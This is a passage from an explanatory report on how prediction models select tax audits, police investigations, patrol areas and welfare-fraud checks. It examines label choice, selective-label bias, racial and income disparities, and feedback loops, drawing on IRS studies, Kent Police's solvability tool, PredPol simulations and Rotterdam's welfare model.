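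The two labels also led to audits of different people. When the random forest predicted whether a return had an error, it selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and no one from the top fifth. When it predicted the size of the error, its audit rate generally rose with income, much as the oracle's did. In the random sample, both the share of returns with errors and the average error size were highest at the top of the income range.

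A model looking for errors can avoid high-income returns even though they have the most errors. Black and colleagues suggest that this is because those errors are harder to predict. Suppose 60% of high-income returns are wrong, but nothing on a return shows which ones. Only 40% of middle-income returns are wrong, but a particular combination of entries identifies a group in which 97% are. A model that ranks returns by the chance of an error will fill its quota with these easy cases, even if the errors are small.

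The random forest that predicted the size of errors would put about 220,000 more honest taxpayers a year through an audit that ended in no change than the one that predicted whether a return had an error. It would also find about $7.2 billion more tax, or roughly $32,000 for each additional no-change audit. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how unpleasant an audit is, which Black and colleagues did not measure.

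They also tried to correct the income pattern without changing the label. When they trained the error-predicting random forest to catch the same share of incorrect returns in every income group, its revenue fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises cost only about $50 million, but the model met this requirement by auditing everyone from the fourth income decile up at the same rate. Changing the label shifted more audits to the highest incomes and also raised revenue.

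### Estimating audit rates by race

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found that the choice of label can also affect racial groups differently (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). According to their July 2024 manuscript, they used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014.

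Like the IRS's own researchers, they had to estimate race, and they calculated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their method multiplies four quantities:

P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black) × P(Black).

It calculates the same product for non-Black people and scales the two results to add up to 1. This assumes that names and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which Elzayn and colleagues accept is probably false. Their main findings were similar when they used neighbourhood alone.

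They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In the weighted method, a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. In the linear method, they fitted a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises, and compared its values at 0 and 1. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audited someone, B whether the person is Black, and b the estimated probability. With accurate probabilities and a large sample, the two estimates approach

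weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b).

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black people more often than non-Black people with the same estimated probability, and the weighted method then underestimates the gap. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability, perhaps because they live in poorer neighbourhoods. The linear method then overestimates the gap. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

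Elzayn and colleagues checked this with North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. They matched about 2.5 million records to tax returns and found that both covariances were positive for taxpayers overall and for people who claimed the EITC. Records from six other states gave similar results. The check was inconclusive for people who did not claim the EITC, so the upper limit is less certain for them.

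| Group | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers, weighted method | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 |
| All taxpayers, linear method | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 |
| EITC claimants, weighted method | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.95 |
| EITC claimants, linear method | 3.73% | 0.85% | 2.89 |

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but this explains only part of the difference. Among EITC claimants alone, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was still 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for other claimants. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

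Prejudiced examiners probably do not explain the racial gap in EITC audit rates, because computers select most EITC returns and do not use race as an input. Larger errors by Black claimants do not explain the gap either. Elzayn and colleagues grouped EITC claimants by how much tax they had underreported, and estimated that the IRS audited Black claimants more often in every group.

### Overclaimed credits or all underreported tax

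Elzayn and colleagues next simulated EITC audits with different aims. One random forest predicted how much a person had overclaimed in refundable credits. Another predicted total underreported tax, including tax on income left off the return. Each selected 1.45% of EITC returns, the actual audit rate for 2014. In the table, substantial business income means gross receipts above $25,000.

| Result | Model predicting overclaimed credits | Model predicting all underreported tax |
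|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate, non-Black claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% |
| Share of audits finding any underreported tax | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Average underreported tax per audit | $5,952 | $10,164 |
| Share of audits of people with substantial business income | 2.8% | 92.7% |
| Underreported tax found per year | $2.30 billion | $4.11 billion |
| Cost of examiners' time per year | $13 million | $134 million |

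The hit rate, the share of audits that found an error, is almost the same for both aims. An IRS manager who compared only hit rates would have no reason to prefer either aim, although the audits selected for one found 79% more tax and reversed the racial gap.

The two aims lead to audits of different kinds of error. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, for instance because the child lived elsewhere for most of the year. The amount overclaimed is limited, since the largest EITC in 2014 was $6,143. Unreported business income has no such limit, and some people hide so much of it that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependant, while the people hiding the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Differences in marriage rates may contribute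 to the errors about children, because an unmarried partner often can't claim a child they help support.

The researchers could not publish the details of the IRS's selection process, so the link between its aim and the actual disparity is partly an inference. The inference is strong because government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and the simulated model with that aim produced a racial gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual gap of just under 2.

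An oracle that knew exactly how much each person had overclaimed would have produced a gap of only 1.08 points, so the aim explains only part of the gap. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father, which makes a valid claim harder for a computer to confirm. They found no evidence that the gap came from predicting the size of an overclaim instead of whether one existed. The kinds of unpaid tax the model counted mattered more.

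### More tax from more expensive audits

The audits that find more tax also take more time and skill. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an ordinary audit of an EITC return costs the IRS about $23 in examiners' time if the person has little or no business income, and about $370 otherwise. Selecting returns to find all underreported tax, rather than just overclaimed credits, would therefore raise the average cost per audit from about $33 to about $340.

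The extra $121 million a year would bring in $1.8 billion more in detected tax, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. When Elzayn and colleagues instead based costs on the hours examiners spent on research audits, the total cost rose from $113 million to $408 million. The gain would then be about $6 for each extra dollar spent, which still seems worthwhile.

This assumes the IRS can pay for the same number of audits. With the lower costs, audits selected by the model aimed at credits found about $177 for every dollar spent, compared with $31 for the model aimed at all tax. With the higher costs, the figures were $20 and $10. With a fixed budget, the IRS might therefore find less tax after the change. These averages somewhat exaggerate the loss, because if the IRS had to cut audits, it would keep the most promising returns on the new list. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that the IRS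 would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term.

Black and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced their fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million. They went down each model's list until the money ran out. Audits chosen by the random forest that predicted the size of errors found $2.2 billion, while those chosen by the one that predicted errors found $3.7 billion. When they ranked tax returns by predicted benefit divided by cost, every model selected low-income people almost exclusively. These results suggest that an agency seeking the most revenue for each dollar it spends may have a financial reason to audit poorer people.

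However, the cost figures in that test are questionable. When returns were ranked by benefit and cost, the random forest that predicted size appeared to find $21.1 billion, or $169 for every dollar spent. Black and colleagues took their costs from ordinary audits, many of them brief exchanges of letters, but counted all the tax that examiners had found by checking returns almost line by line. A postal audit can also be cheap because the taxpayer never replies and the audit closes by default after little work.

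Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, reached the opposite conclusion about where money is best spent. Using the IRS's internal accounts and detailed enforcement records, they estimated that another dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Their measures of cost and revenue differ from those of Black and colleagues, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, their detailed accounting records make it doubtful that audits of poorer people offer the best return.

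Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance substantially, while postal audits sometimes reduce it. The simulations count only the tax found on the return under audit, so they may undervalue a shift towards complicated cases that require a meeting.

The IRS would need suitable staff to make that shift. Black and colleagues report that the number of examiners handling audits by mail fell by 15% between 2010 and 2019, while the number handling them in person fell by 25 to 40%. The IRS has lost many more auditors since 2024. Training an examiner to trace business income also takes much longer than replacing a scoring model.

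### What random audits miss

A random audit can't reveal income that the examiner fails to find. Black and colleagues and Henderson and colleagues both cite earlier work finding that the NRP understates evasion by people with high incomes. The IRS corrects statistically for undetected income when it estimates the tax gap, but the simulations use the amounts that examiners found.

If research examiners can't find hidden income, ordinary examiners probably can't either, so the simulated revenue might be about right for the IRS as it is now. But a model trained on the research audits will classify well-hidden evasion as honest reporting, and so will the oracle. Elzayn and colleagues think this matters little for their work on the EITC because the undetected income belongs mostly to people with the highest incomes.

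The sample is also small for a test of rules that select very few people. Black and colleagues had about 18,000 returns in their test data. If every return had the same weight, 0.644% of them would be only 116 returns. The true number depends on the weights, but a few unusually large errors could noticeably change the estimated revenue.

The samples in all three studies end with tax year 2014, and the people in them were responding to the selection rules of the time. If the IRS started looking mainly for hidden business income, some business owners might report more of it and others might hide it better. The simulations can't show which response would be more common. Their revenue figures are also amounts detected, with no reduction for appeals or for debts that the IRS never collects.

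A larger and more recent sample would help with some of these problems, but research audits are expensive. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that one costs about $264 for an EITC return without substantial business income, more than 11 times as much as an ordinary audit of such a return. Research audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. When Henderson and colleagues picked returns from the NRP sample at random, 53% had less than $200 of underreported tax.

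### Choosing useful audits without losing the estimate

Henderson and colleagues propose using one set of audits both to find unpaid tax and to estimate it for the whole population. If the IRS simply audited the returns with the highest predicted errors, it would learn little about everyone else. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, favours those returns but leaves the final choice partly to chance. It works as follows:

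1. A random forest predicts the underreported tax on each return.
2. The IRS can set aside some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. A formula converts the predictions into scores without changing their order. One version is score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(r − k))), where r is the predicted amount and k is the prediction for the last return that would fit within the audit budget if the IRS took only the highest.
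4. The method sorts returns into groups with similar scores. For each remaining audit it picks a group at random, with a probability proportional to the group's average score, and then picks a return at random within that group.

If three groups had average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the method would choose them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours high predictions. With α near zero, the scores are nearly equal, so selection is close to random. With a higher α, the method finds more tax but the population estimate is less precise. The IRS can set a minimum probability for each group to limit this loss of precision.

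Because the method records each return's chance of selection, the IRS can give more weight to returns that were unlikely to be chosen. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many repeated selections.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on NRP returns from 2006 to 2014. Each year a rule could select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the audit results became available a year late, as they often would for the IRS. In the first two years, every rule selected returns at random. They repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

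In the table, bias is the difference between the average estimate across all repetitions and the true average underreporting. Spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across repetitions. Both are percentages of the true average.

| Selection rule | Tax found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
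| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more tax | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, better precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much tax as random selection, and almost as much as taking only the highest predictions. It also removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied widely. In this test, the typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 25% for this version, 19% for the highest predictions alone, and 10% for the mixture with random audits, even though the mixture was biased.

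Henderson and colleagues prefer the unbiased method because many government programmes need estimates with a statistical guarantee, and the IRS treats unbiasedness as a priority. Larger samples also strengthen the case for their method, because sampling error falls roughly with the square root of the number of audits. With 15,000 audits instead of 600, a spread of 24.5% would shrink to about 5%. A model's bias might also shrink as it learned from more data, but nothing guarantees this.

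### Research audits chosen by AI

The IRS has tried using AI to select its research sample. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, it began a pilot in the 2019 filing season, choosing 4,000 returns with AI and 4,000 with the traditional method. The following year it used AI to choose the whole sample of about 1,500. In 2021 it chose 4,000 returns using two different AI samples.

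GAO criticised the IRS for not fully documenting who was responsible for each step and which variables the models used. It warned that the IRS could lose knowledge of how the models worked and apply them inconsistently. In response, the IRS drafted a memo naming the people responsible and added details of the variables and code to a technical document. GAO said these changes would help the IRS use the models effectively.

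The missing records matter more for a research sample than for ordinary audits. To use an AI-selected sample as a baseline, researchers need to know each return's chance of being selected, which depends on the exact model and variables. If the IRS changes the model and loses the old version, researchers may not be able to tell whether measured errors rose because taxpayers made more of them or because the way of selecting returns changed.

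Every return also needs some chance of selection. If the AI method gives certain returns no chance, weighting the others can't make up for leaving them out. A very small chance is better but may leave too few cases to study. Suppose 2% of taxpayers use a new form of evasion that the model rates as low risk. A simple random sample of 4,000 would include about 80 of them. If the AI method picked them at a tenth of the average rate, it would include about 8. A later model trained on that sample would have little chance to learn the pattern, which could create a feedback loop between the research audits and the ordinary ones.

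The 2019 design let the IRS compare the AI-selected returns with a traditional sample from the same year. The IRS lost this safeguard when it switched entirely to the AI method. The second year's small sample would have been a problem under any method, since an estimate from 1,500 random audits has about three times the sampling error of one from 15,000.

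## Police solvability scores and patrol forecasts

Police forces seldom have anything like the IRS's research audits, so they mostly judge their choice of cases by their own records. Some forces use a solvability score, which estimates how likely they are to solve a reported crime, to help decide which crimes to keep investigating. The easy cases for this score are crimes with a named suspect and a victim willing to cooperate. Some forces have also decided where to send patrols using software that forecasts crime from past records, and the easy cases for these forecasts are offences in places where officers already spend their time.

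### From burglary to minor assault

By the late 1960s, American researchers were studying what helps police catch offenders. Greenberg and colleagues published a decision model for felony investigations in 1977, and Eck published a replication of a burglary model in 1979. Police can use such a model to decide, from what officers learn in the initial investigation, whether a case deserves more detective time. Researchers call the facts that predict success solvability factors. In *Solving Violent Crime*, Olphin (2015) applied the idea to violent crime and compared a statistical model with the experience-based method that West Midlands Police used to allocate cases.

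Kent Police, a large force in south-east England, began developing its own score in 2017. *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) explains that recorded assaults and public order offences in England and Wales had doubled in five years, mainly because of changes to the recording rules. The number of charges and cautions had stayed almost the same, so police were solving a much smaller share of recorded cases.

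### Eight questions

The Kent tool covers minor assaults and public order offences, but not domestic abuse or hate crime. After the initial investigation, control room staff answer eight yes-or-no questions. Each "yes" adds points to a starting value of −6.758.

| Question | Points for "yes" | Effect on the odds of solving the case |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a named suspect? | 3.464 | × 32 |
| Does the victim support a prosecution? | 2.387 | × 11 |
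| Is there forensic evidence? | 1.904 | × 6.7 |
| Did someone report the crime within 28 days? | 1.606 | × 5.0 |
| Is there evidence from police officers? | 1.413 | × 4.1 |
| Is there useful CCTV footage? | 0.676 | × 2.0 |
| Is the crime connected to other cases? | 0.629 | × 1.9 |
| Is there a cooperative witness? | 0.380 | × 1.5 |

The software converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−total)).

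A promptly reported crime with a named suspect and a willing victim, but nothing else, scores 0.67. The score is only 0.15 if there is a willing victim, a witness and CCTV footage, but nobody can name the suspect.

Cases that score at least 0.5 go forward for investigation. For the rest, staff answer a second set of questions about the public interest, such as whether the same suspect has harmed the victim before or is on bail. Certain answers send the case to a supervisor, who can still order an investigation. Otherwise the software, which doesn't show staff the score, advises them to close the case unless new evidence appears.

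McFadzien and colleagues built the model from 1,004 Kent cases from 2016, 482 of which had ended in a detection. A detection means a charge, a caution, a community resolution or a penalty notice, so the model doesn't predict convictions. The researchers left out whether the victim had been drinking and who had reported the crime. Both had some predictive value, but they thought it would be unacceptable to treat drunk victims differently from sober ones or to favour some informants over others.

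Read as a probability, the score overstates the chance of detection, because nearly half of the cases in the sample were detected, compared with about 12% of eligible cases in Kent that year. After a standard adjustment for this difference, a score of 0.67 corresponds to a chance of roughly 22%.

### Results on old cases and new ones

McFadzien and colleagues then tried the tool on another 931 cases from 2016, chosen at random.

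| Tool's recommendation | Detected | Not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | 113 | 176 | 289 |
| Do not investigate further | 26 | 616 | 642 |

The tool recommended 31% of the cases, and 39% of these had ended in a detection, compared with 15% of the whole sample. The rate is higher only because the tool leaves cases out, and the police would have solved 26 fewer crimes by following it. McFadzien and colleagues describe these misses as about 3% of cases, which is correct for all 931 cases, but they are 19% of the 139 detections.

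The main benefit was less work on cases that went unsolved. Kent had pursued 73% of the cases it failed to solve, and the tool would have reduced this to 22%. Assuming Kent pursued every case it solved, the overall share pursued would have fallen from about 77% to 31%.

Kent began using the tool across the force in January 2018. In the first six months staff applied it to 7,947 cases, and it sent 3,427 of them (43%) for further investigation. Of those, 175 ended in a detection, a rate of 5%, compared with 39% in the test. The ranking still had some value, because the detection rate was 2.7 times as high in the top quarter of the recommended cases as in the bottom quarter.

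### Investigating low-scored cases at random

These results do not resolve the problem of selective labels, since a case that Kent closes because of a low score will almost certainly stay unsolved. Kent therefore sent a random check sample of cases for full investigation, whatever the tool recommended. McFadzien and Sherman (2021) report the results in *Hold them or fold them*.

| Tool's recommendation | Cases investigated | Detections | Detection rate |
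|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | 360 | 19 | 5.3% |
| Do not investigate further | 428 | 3 | 0.7% |

Detectives solved one in 19 of the recommended cases, compared with one in 143 of the others. This is much better evidence than the test on old cases, and few of the forces and agencies that use scores have anything comparable. But detectives solved only three of the low-scored cases, so the share of solvable crimes that the tool misses is uncertain. The estimate is 3 out of 22, or 14%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 35%. McFadzien and Sherman consider the tool more accurate than in its original tests, but a fall in the missed share from 19% to 14% could easily be chance.

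Detectives investigated all of the randomly chosen cases but solved fewer than 3% of them, so using the tool to close cases probably wasn't the main reason for Kent's low detection rate in 2018. The cases that reached the tool may have been harder than those in the 2016 data, perhaps because officers had already dealt with the simplest ones.

The people who produced this evidence had a stake in the tool. Kent's chief constable and two of his officers co-wrote the 2020 paper, and Kent Police helped fund the later study. Still, a random check is harder to bias than a comparison in which researchers choose the cases.

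### Scarce detectives and past neglect

The argument for the tool rests partly on a shortage of detectives. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, found in 2021/22 that fewer than 5% of staff in Kent's domestic abuse teams were detectives with the appropriate accreditation, against an ideal of 25%. Dropping hopeless cases of minor assault frees time that a force could spend on more serious ones. McFadzien and colleagues also argue that asking the same questions about every case makes decisions more consistent than leaving them to individual officers in different parts of the county. They didn't measure how officers used the time saved, so the benefit to more serious cases is plausible but unproven.

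The main objection to solvability scores is that a model trained on past investigations may underrate the kinds of cases police neglected. Suppose police have 1,000 cases of each of two types of assault, and could solve 10% of each type if they investigated every case. If they pursued 90% of the first type and 30% of the second, their records will show 90 detections of the first and 30 of the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first type as three times as solvable, although the difference comes from how many cases police pursued. If the force then stops pursuing the second type, next year's records will show no detections of that type, and the model will seem to have been right.

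Kent's random sample is a good but incomplete answer to this objection. Detectives solved very few of the low-scored cases they investigated. But even without a score, they could see how weak the evidence was, so they may have put less effort into those cases.

The sample also can't show whether the answers to the eight questions resulted from neglect. A "no" for CCTV may mean that there was no camera or that nobody checked. Victims may stop supporting a prosecution because the police were slow to respond. HMICFRS found delays in applying the tool and warned that they reduced the chance of recovering CCTV footage and might lead victims to withdraw. It agreed with every decision to investigate that it examined, but found some mistaken decisions not to investigate, as one would expect from a score that depends on a hurried initial investigation. One involved a vulnerable repeat victim, and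 others involved possible CCTV evidence.

### Whether forces still use such scores

The 2021/22 inspection confirmed that Kent was still using the tool and had extended it to other low-level crimes such as criminal damage. The investigation chapters of the next two inspection reports don't mention it, so it is unclear whether Kent uses it now. The practice of concentrating on promising cases has continued. In the 2023–25 inspection, HMICFRS described sergeants who removed cases without viable leads and focused their teams on "solving the solvable".

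Kent's recent records would be a poor basis for a new model. According to HMICFRS's *PEEL 2025–27* (2026), only 48 of the 72 cases reviewed had the correct outcome recorded. Staff had closed nine of the other 24 with enquiries outstanding, and in some cases had recorded the suspect as unknown although police had identified one. Supervision at closure was effective in only 49 of 73 cases. A model trained on such records would learn from wrong outcomes and wrong answers to the most important of the eight questions.

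Other forces have adopted similar tools. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page lists Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset as well as Kent. Norfolk tested a separate algorithm for burglary. IEEE Spectrum's *Norfolk Constabulary Using Controversial Algorithm to Help Decide if Burglary Investigation Warranted* reports that an officer still visited every burgled house and that staff could override the algorithm's recommendations. Norfolk didn't say how many "unsolvable" cases staff investigated anyway. That number could not replace a random check, because staff presumably override the algorithm in the cases they find most promising.

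### Forecasting where to patrol

A solvability score ranks crimes already in the records, while a patrol forecast can also affect which crimes are recorded, because officers find some offences simply by being in the area.

PredPol, the best-known forecasting software, borrows a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The predicted rate of crime in an area at time t is

background rate + the sum, over past incidents, of θ × ω × exp(−ω × time since the incident).

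Each incident therefore raises the forecast for a while. θ controls the size of the rise, and ω controls how quickly it fades. PredPol's forecasts use only the type, place and time of past incidents. As Jabri describes, such software can divide a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and direct officers to the riskiest ones on each shift.

Kent was the first British force to use PredPol but dropped it in 2018 after five years. John Phillips, a Kent superintendent who co-wrote the paper on the solvability tool, said PredPol had been good at predicting where crimes would happen. According to The Week's *Can you police by machine?*, he added that it was harder to show that the police had used this information to reduce crime.

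### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used drug crime in Oakland, California, to examine what happens when police records give a biased picture of crime. They trained a published version of PredPol's algorithm on the city's 2010 records and simulated where it would send police in 2011. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining census data with a national survey.

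The forecasts differed greatly from the estimated pattern of drug use. They repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that this could unfairly target minorities and people in poorer areas. When Lum and Isaac assumed that the extra patrols would find extra crime, the forecasts became even more concentrated.

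One objection is that people don't always commit drug offences where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the research group where Lum worked, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Even if the records were representative at first, extra patrols in some places would make them unrepresentative.

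That is a fair reply about whether the loop exists, but the size of the mismatch in Oakland depends on the estimates. Drug possession is also an extreme example, because few people report it and police mostly find it themselves. Victims report many burglaries regardless of where police patrol.

### Two districts with nearly equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically why the loop occurs. In its main example, an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime when patrolling district A and an 11% chance in district B. The paper assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, so B should get 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4%.

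Suppose a city has 1,000 patrols a year. It splits them evenly in the first year, then divides them each year in proportion to the incidents that patrols found the year before.

| Year | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |
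| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The split is correct in the second year. But B then has more incidents on record both because its crime rate is slightly higher and because it has more patrols. The city treats the whole difference as evidence of crime, so the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by 10% every year. The crime rates never change, so this growth is entirely selection drift. The total number of incidents found rises only from 105 to 110, so the patrols' overall hit rate gives little sign of the drift.

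Ensign and colleagues model patrol forecasts with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of that colour. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, B's share of the balls approaches 100% in the long run. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting records and luck. In that case, if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

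The long-run outcome can take an extremely long time to appear, however, because the urn keeps every old record. Ignoring chance variation, if A and B start with the same number of records, A's total would have to grow about a thousandfold before B had twice as many as A. The simplified city drifts much faster because it discards its records each year. How much the loop matters in practice therefore depends partly on how quickly the software discards old records.

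### Crimes that residents report

Residents can report crimes in either district, wherever the officer is. These reports weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run split when a forecast combines residents' reports with incidents found by patrols. Applying it to crime rates of 10% and 11%, and assuming that reports accurately reflect crime, gives these results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on incidents found by patrols | B's long-run share of patrols |
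|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 52.4% |

With equal weights, the remaining error is only about one percentage point, but it is larger when the districts' crime rates differ substantially. If the rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, B should get 75% of patrols but would get 82%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise the larger error because a forecast is most useful when crime rates differ. Still, their formula implies that the most extreme result, in which one district gets every patrol, requires a system that learns only from what patrols find.

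### Giving less weight to what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards a share of the incidents that patrols find, and the share is larger in districts with more patrols. With two districts, the force keeps each incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols.

In year 11 in the simplified city, B has 72.2% of the patrols and A has 27.8%. Patrols find about 79.4 incidents in B, and the city keeps 27.8% of them, or 22.1. They find 27.8 incidents in A, and the city keeps 72.2% of them, or 20.1. The ratio of 22.1 to 20.1 is 1.1, which is the true ratio of the crime rates, so B's share of patrols returns to 52.4% the next year.

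The city could get the same answer without discarding anything by dividing each district's incidents by the number of patrols there. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is the logic of survey weighting, which also lets the IRS make estimates from audits selected with unequal probabilities. The correction should apply only to incidents that patrols find, since in the model residents' reports don't depend on patrols. The correction also requires some patrols in every district.

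Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the Oakland data. The neighbourhood with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, while another, chosen at random, had 7. Their estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. In proportion to those rates, the first neighbourhood should have received 61% of the patrols. When the urn was updated only with data from patrols, that neighbourhood ended up with all of them. With the correction, its share settled near 61%.

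They also ran PredPol's algorithm, training it on the previous 180 days of simulated records. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct split. Filtering the incidents before the algorithm received them brought the forecasts close to the correct split on average, though they remained noisy. A police force could apply this filter without access to the software's code, but it would have to record whether each incident was discovered by a patrol or reported by a resident.

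### Evidence from real patrols

The urn model leaves out deterrence. If officers prevent crimes by being visible, a heavily patrolled district may record fewer incidents, which would weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction might fail if people in some areas report less of the crime they experience.

Field studies give a more mixed picture than the simulations. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler report a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which patrols followed either an algorithm's forecasts or maps drawn by police analysts. The share of arrests that involved minorities did not differ significantly between the two. One limitation is that Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop PredPol's method. A more basic one is that the analysts also worked from past crime records, so the trial could show whether the algorithm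 was worse than existing practice, but not whether both sent officers to the wrong places. Researchers also compare the hit rates of police searches between groups, but neither hit rates nor arrest shares show how much crime patrols would have found elsewhere.

Jabri found that patrols in the areas PredPol selected reduced serious crime, which supports the point about deterrence, but also affected some kinds of arrest in racially disproportionate ways. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe et al. tested whether greater awareness among officers or a dedicated police car could reduce crime in forecast areas. Marked cars seemed to reduce property crime, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that the result wasn't statistically significant. None of these studies followed a system long enough to test the long-run concentration that Ensign and colleagues predict.

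Police inspectors still encourage forecasting. In 2026 HMICFRS told Kent Police to make better use of historical crime data, call logs, demographic trends and environmental factors to predict demand, and to match police presence to it. Call logs depend less on where officers patrol than incidents found by patrols do, so the risk of a feedback loop depends heavily on how a force combines the two. The recommendation does not ask Kent to separate them or to adjust for where officers have already been.

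## Welfare-fraud models in Britain and the Netherlands

Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have each used a trained model to pick out benefit claims for closer checks. Both Dutch cities have stopped using theirs. DWP still runs one model and was testing another in 2026.

A model may flag one group far more often than others because it selects cases that are easy to find or prove, because it was trained on records in which earlier staff concentrated on that group, or because it predicts badly. Telling these explanations apart requires both the scores and the results of the checks, and outsiders have seen much more of this data for some of these models than for others.

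### Rotterdam's training data

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 it ranked them with a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build, and in an average year it investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. It suspended the model in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with the magazine WIRED, later obtained the model and its code, along with training data that the city had left in a file by mistake. The journalists published their findings in 2023.

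The target label was whether an earlier investigation had found fraud, but the city counted any breach of the rules as fraud, deliberate or not. Someone who forgot to report a new flatmate could get the same label as someone who hid a second income. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

The model was trained on roughly 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated. The city had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips, the model's own scores, or "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a group with the same age mix as all welfare recipients would have included about 880.

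A mixture like this can make one group look riskier than another when it isn't. Suppose tips uncover a breach 60% of the time and theme investigations 30% of the time, for women and men alike. If 80% of the women in the records came from tips and 80% of the men came from theme investigations, 54% of the women but only 36% of the men will have the fraud label. A model trained on these records will rate women as riskier, although the difference comes entirely from how the city chose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports describes this mechanism without figures and could not tell which groups it had affected.

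### Who received high scores

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If that held for ordinary recipients, 21% of whom had broken a rule, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 breaches instead of 210. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's error curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the evaluation was right, but nearly 700 of the 1,000 people investigated would still have broken no rule.

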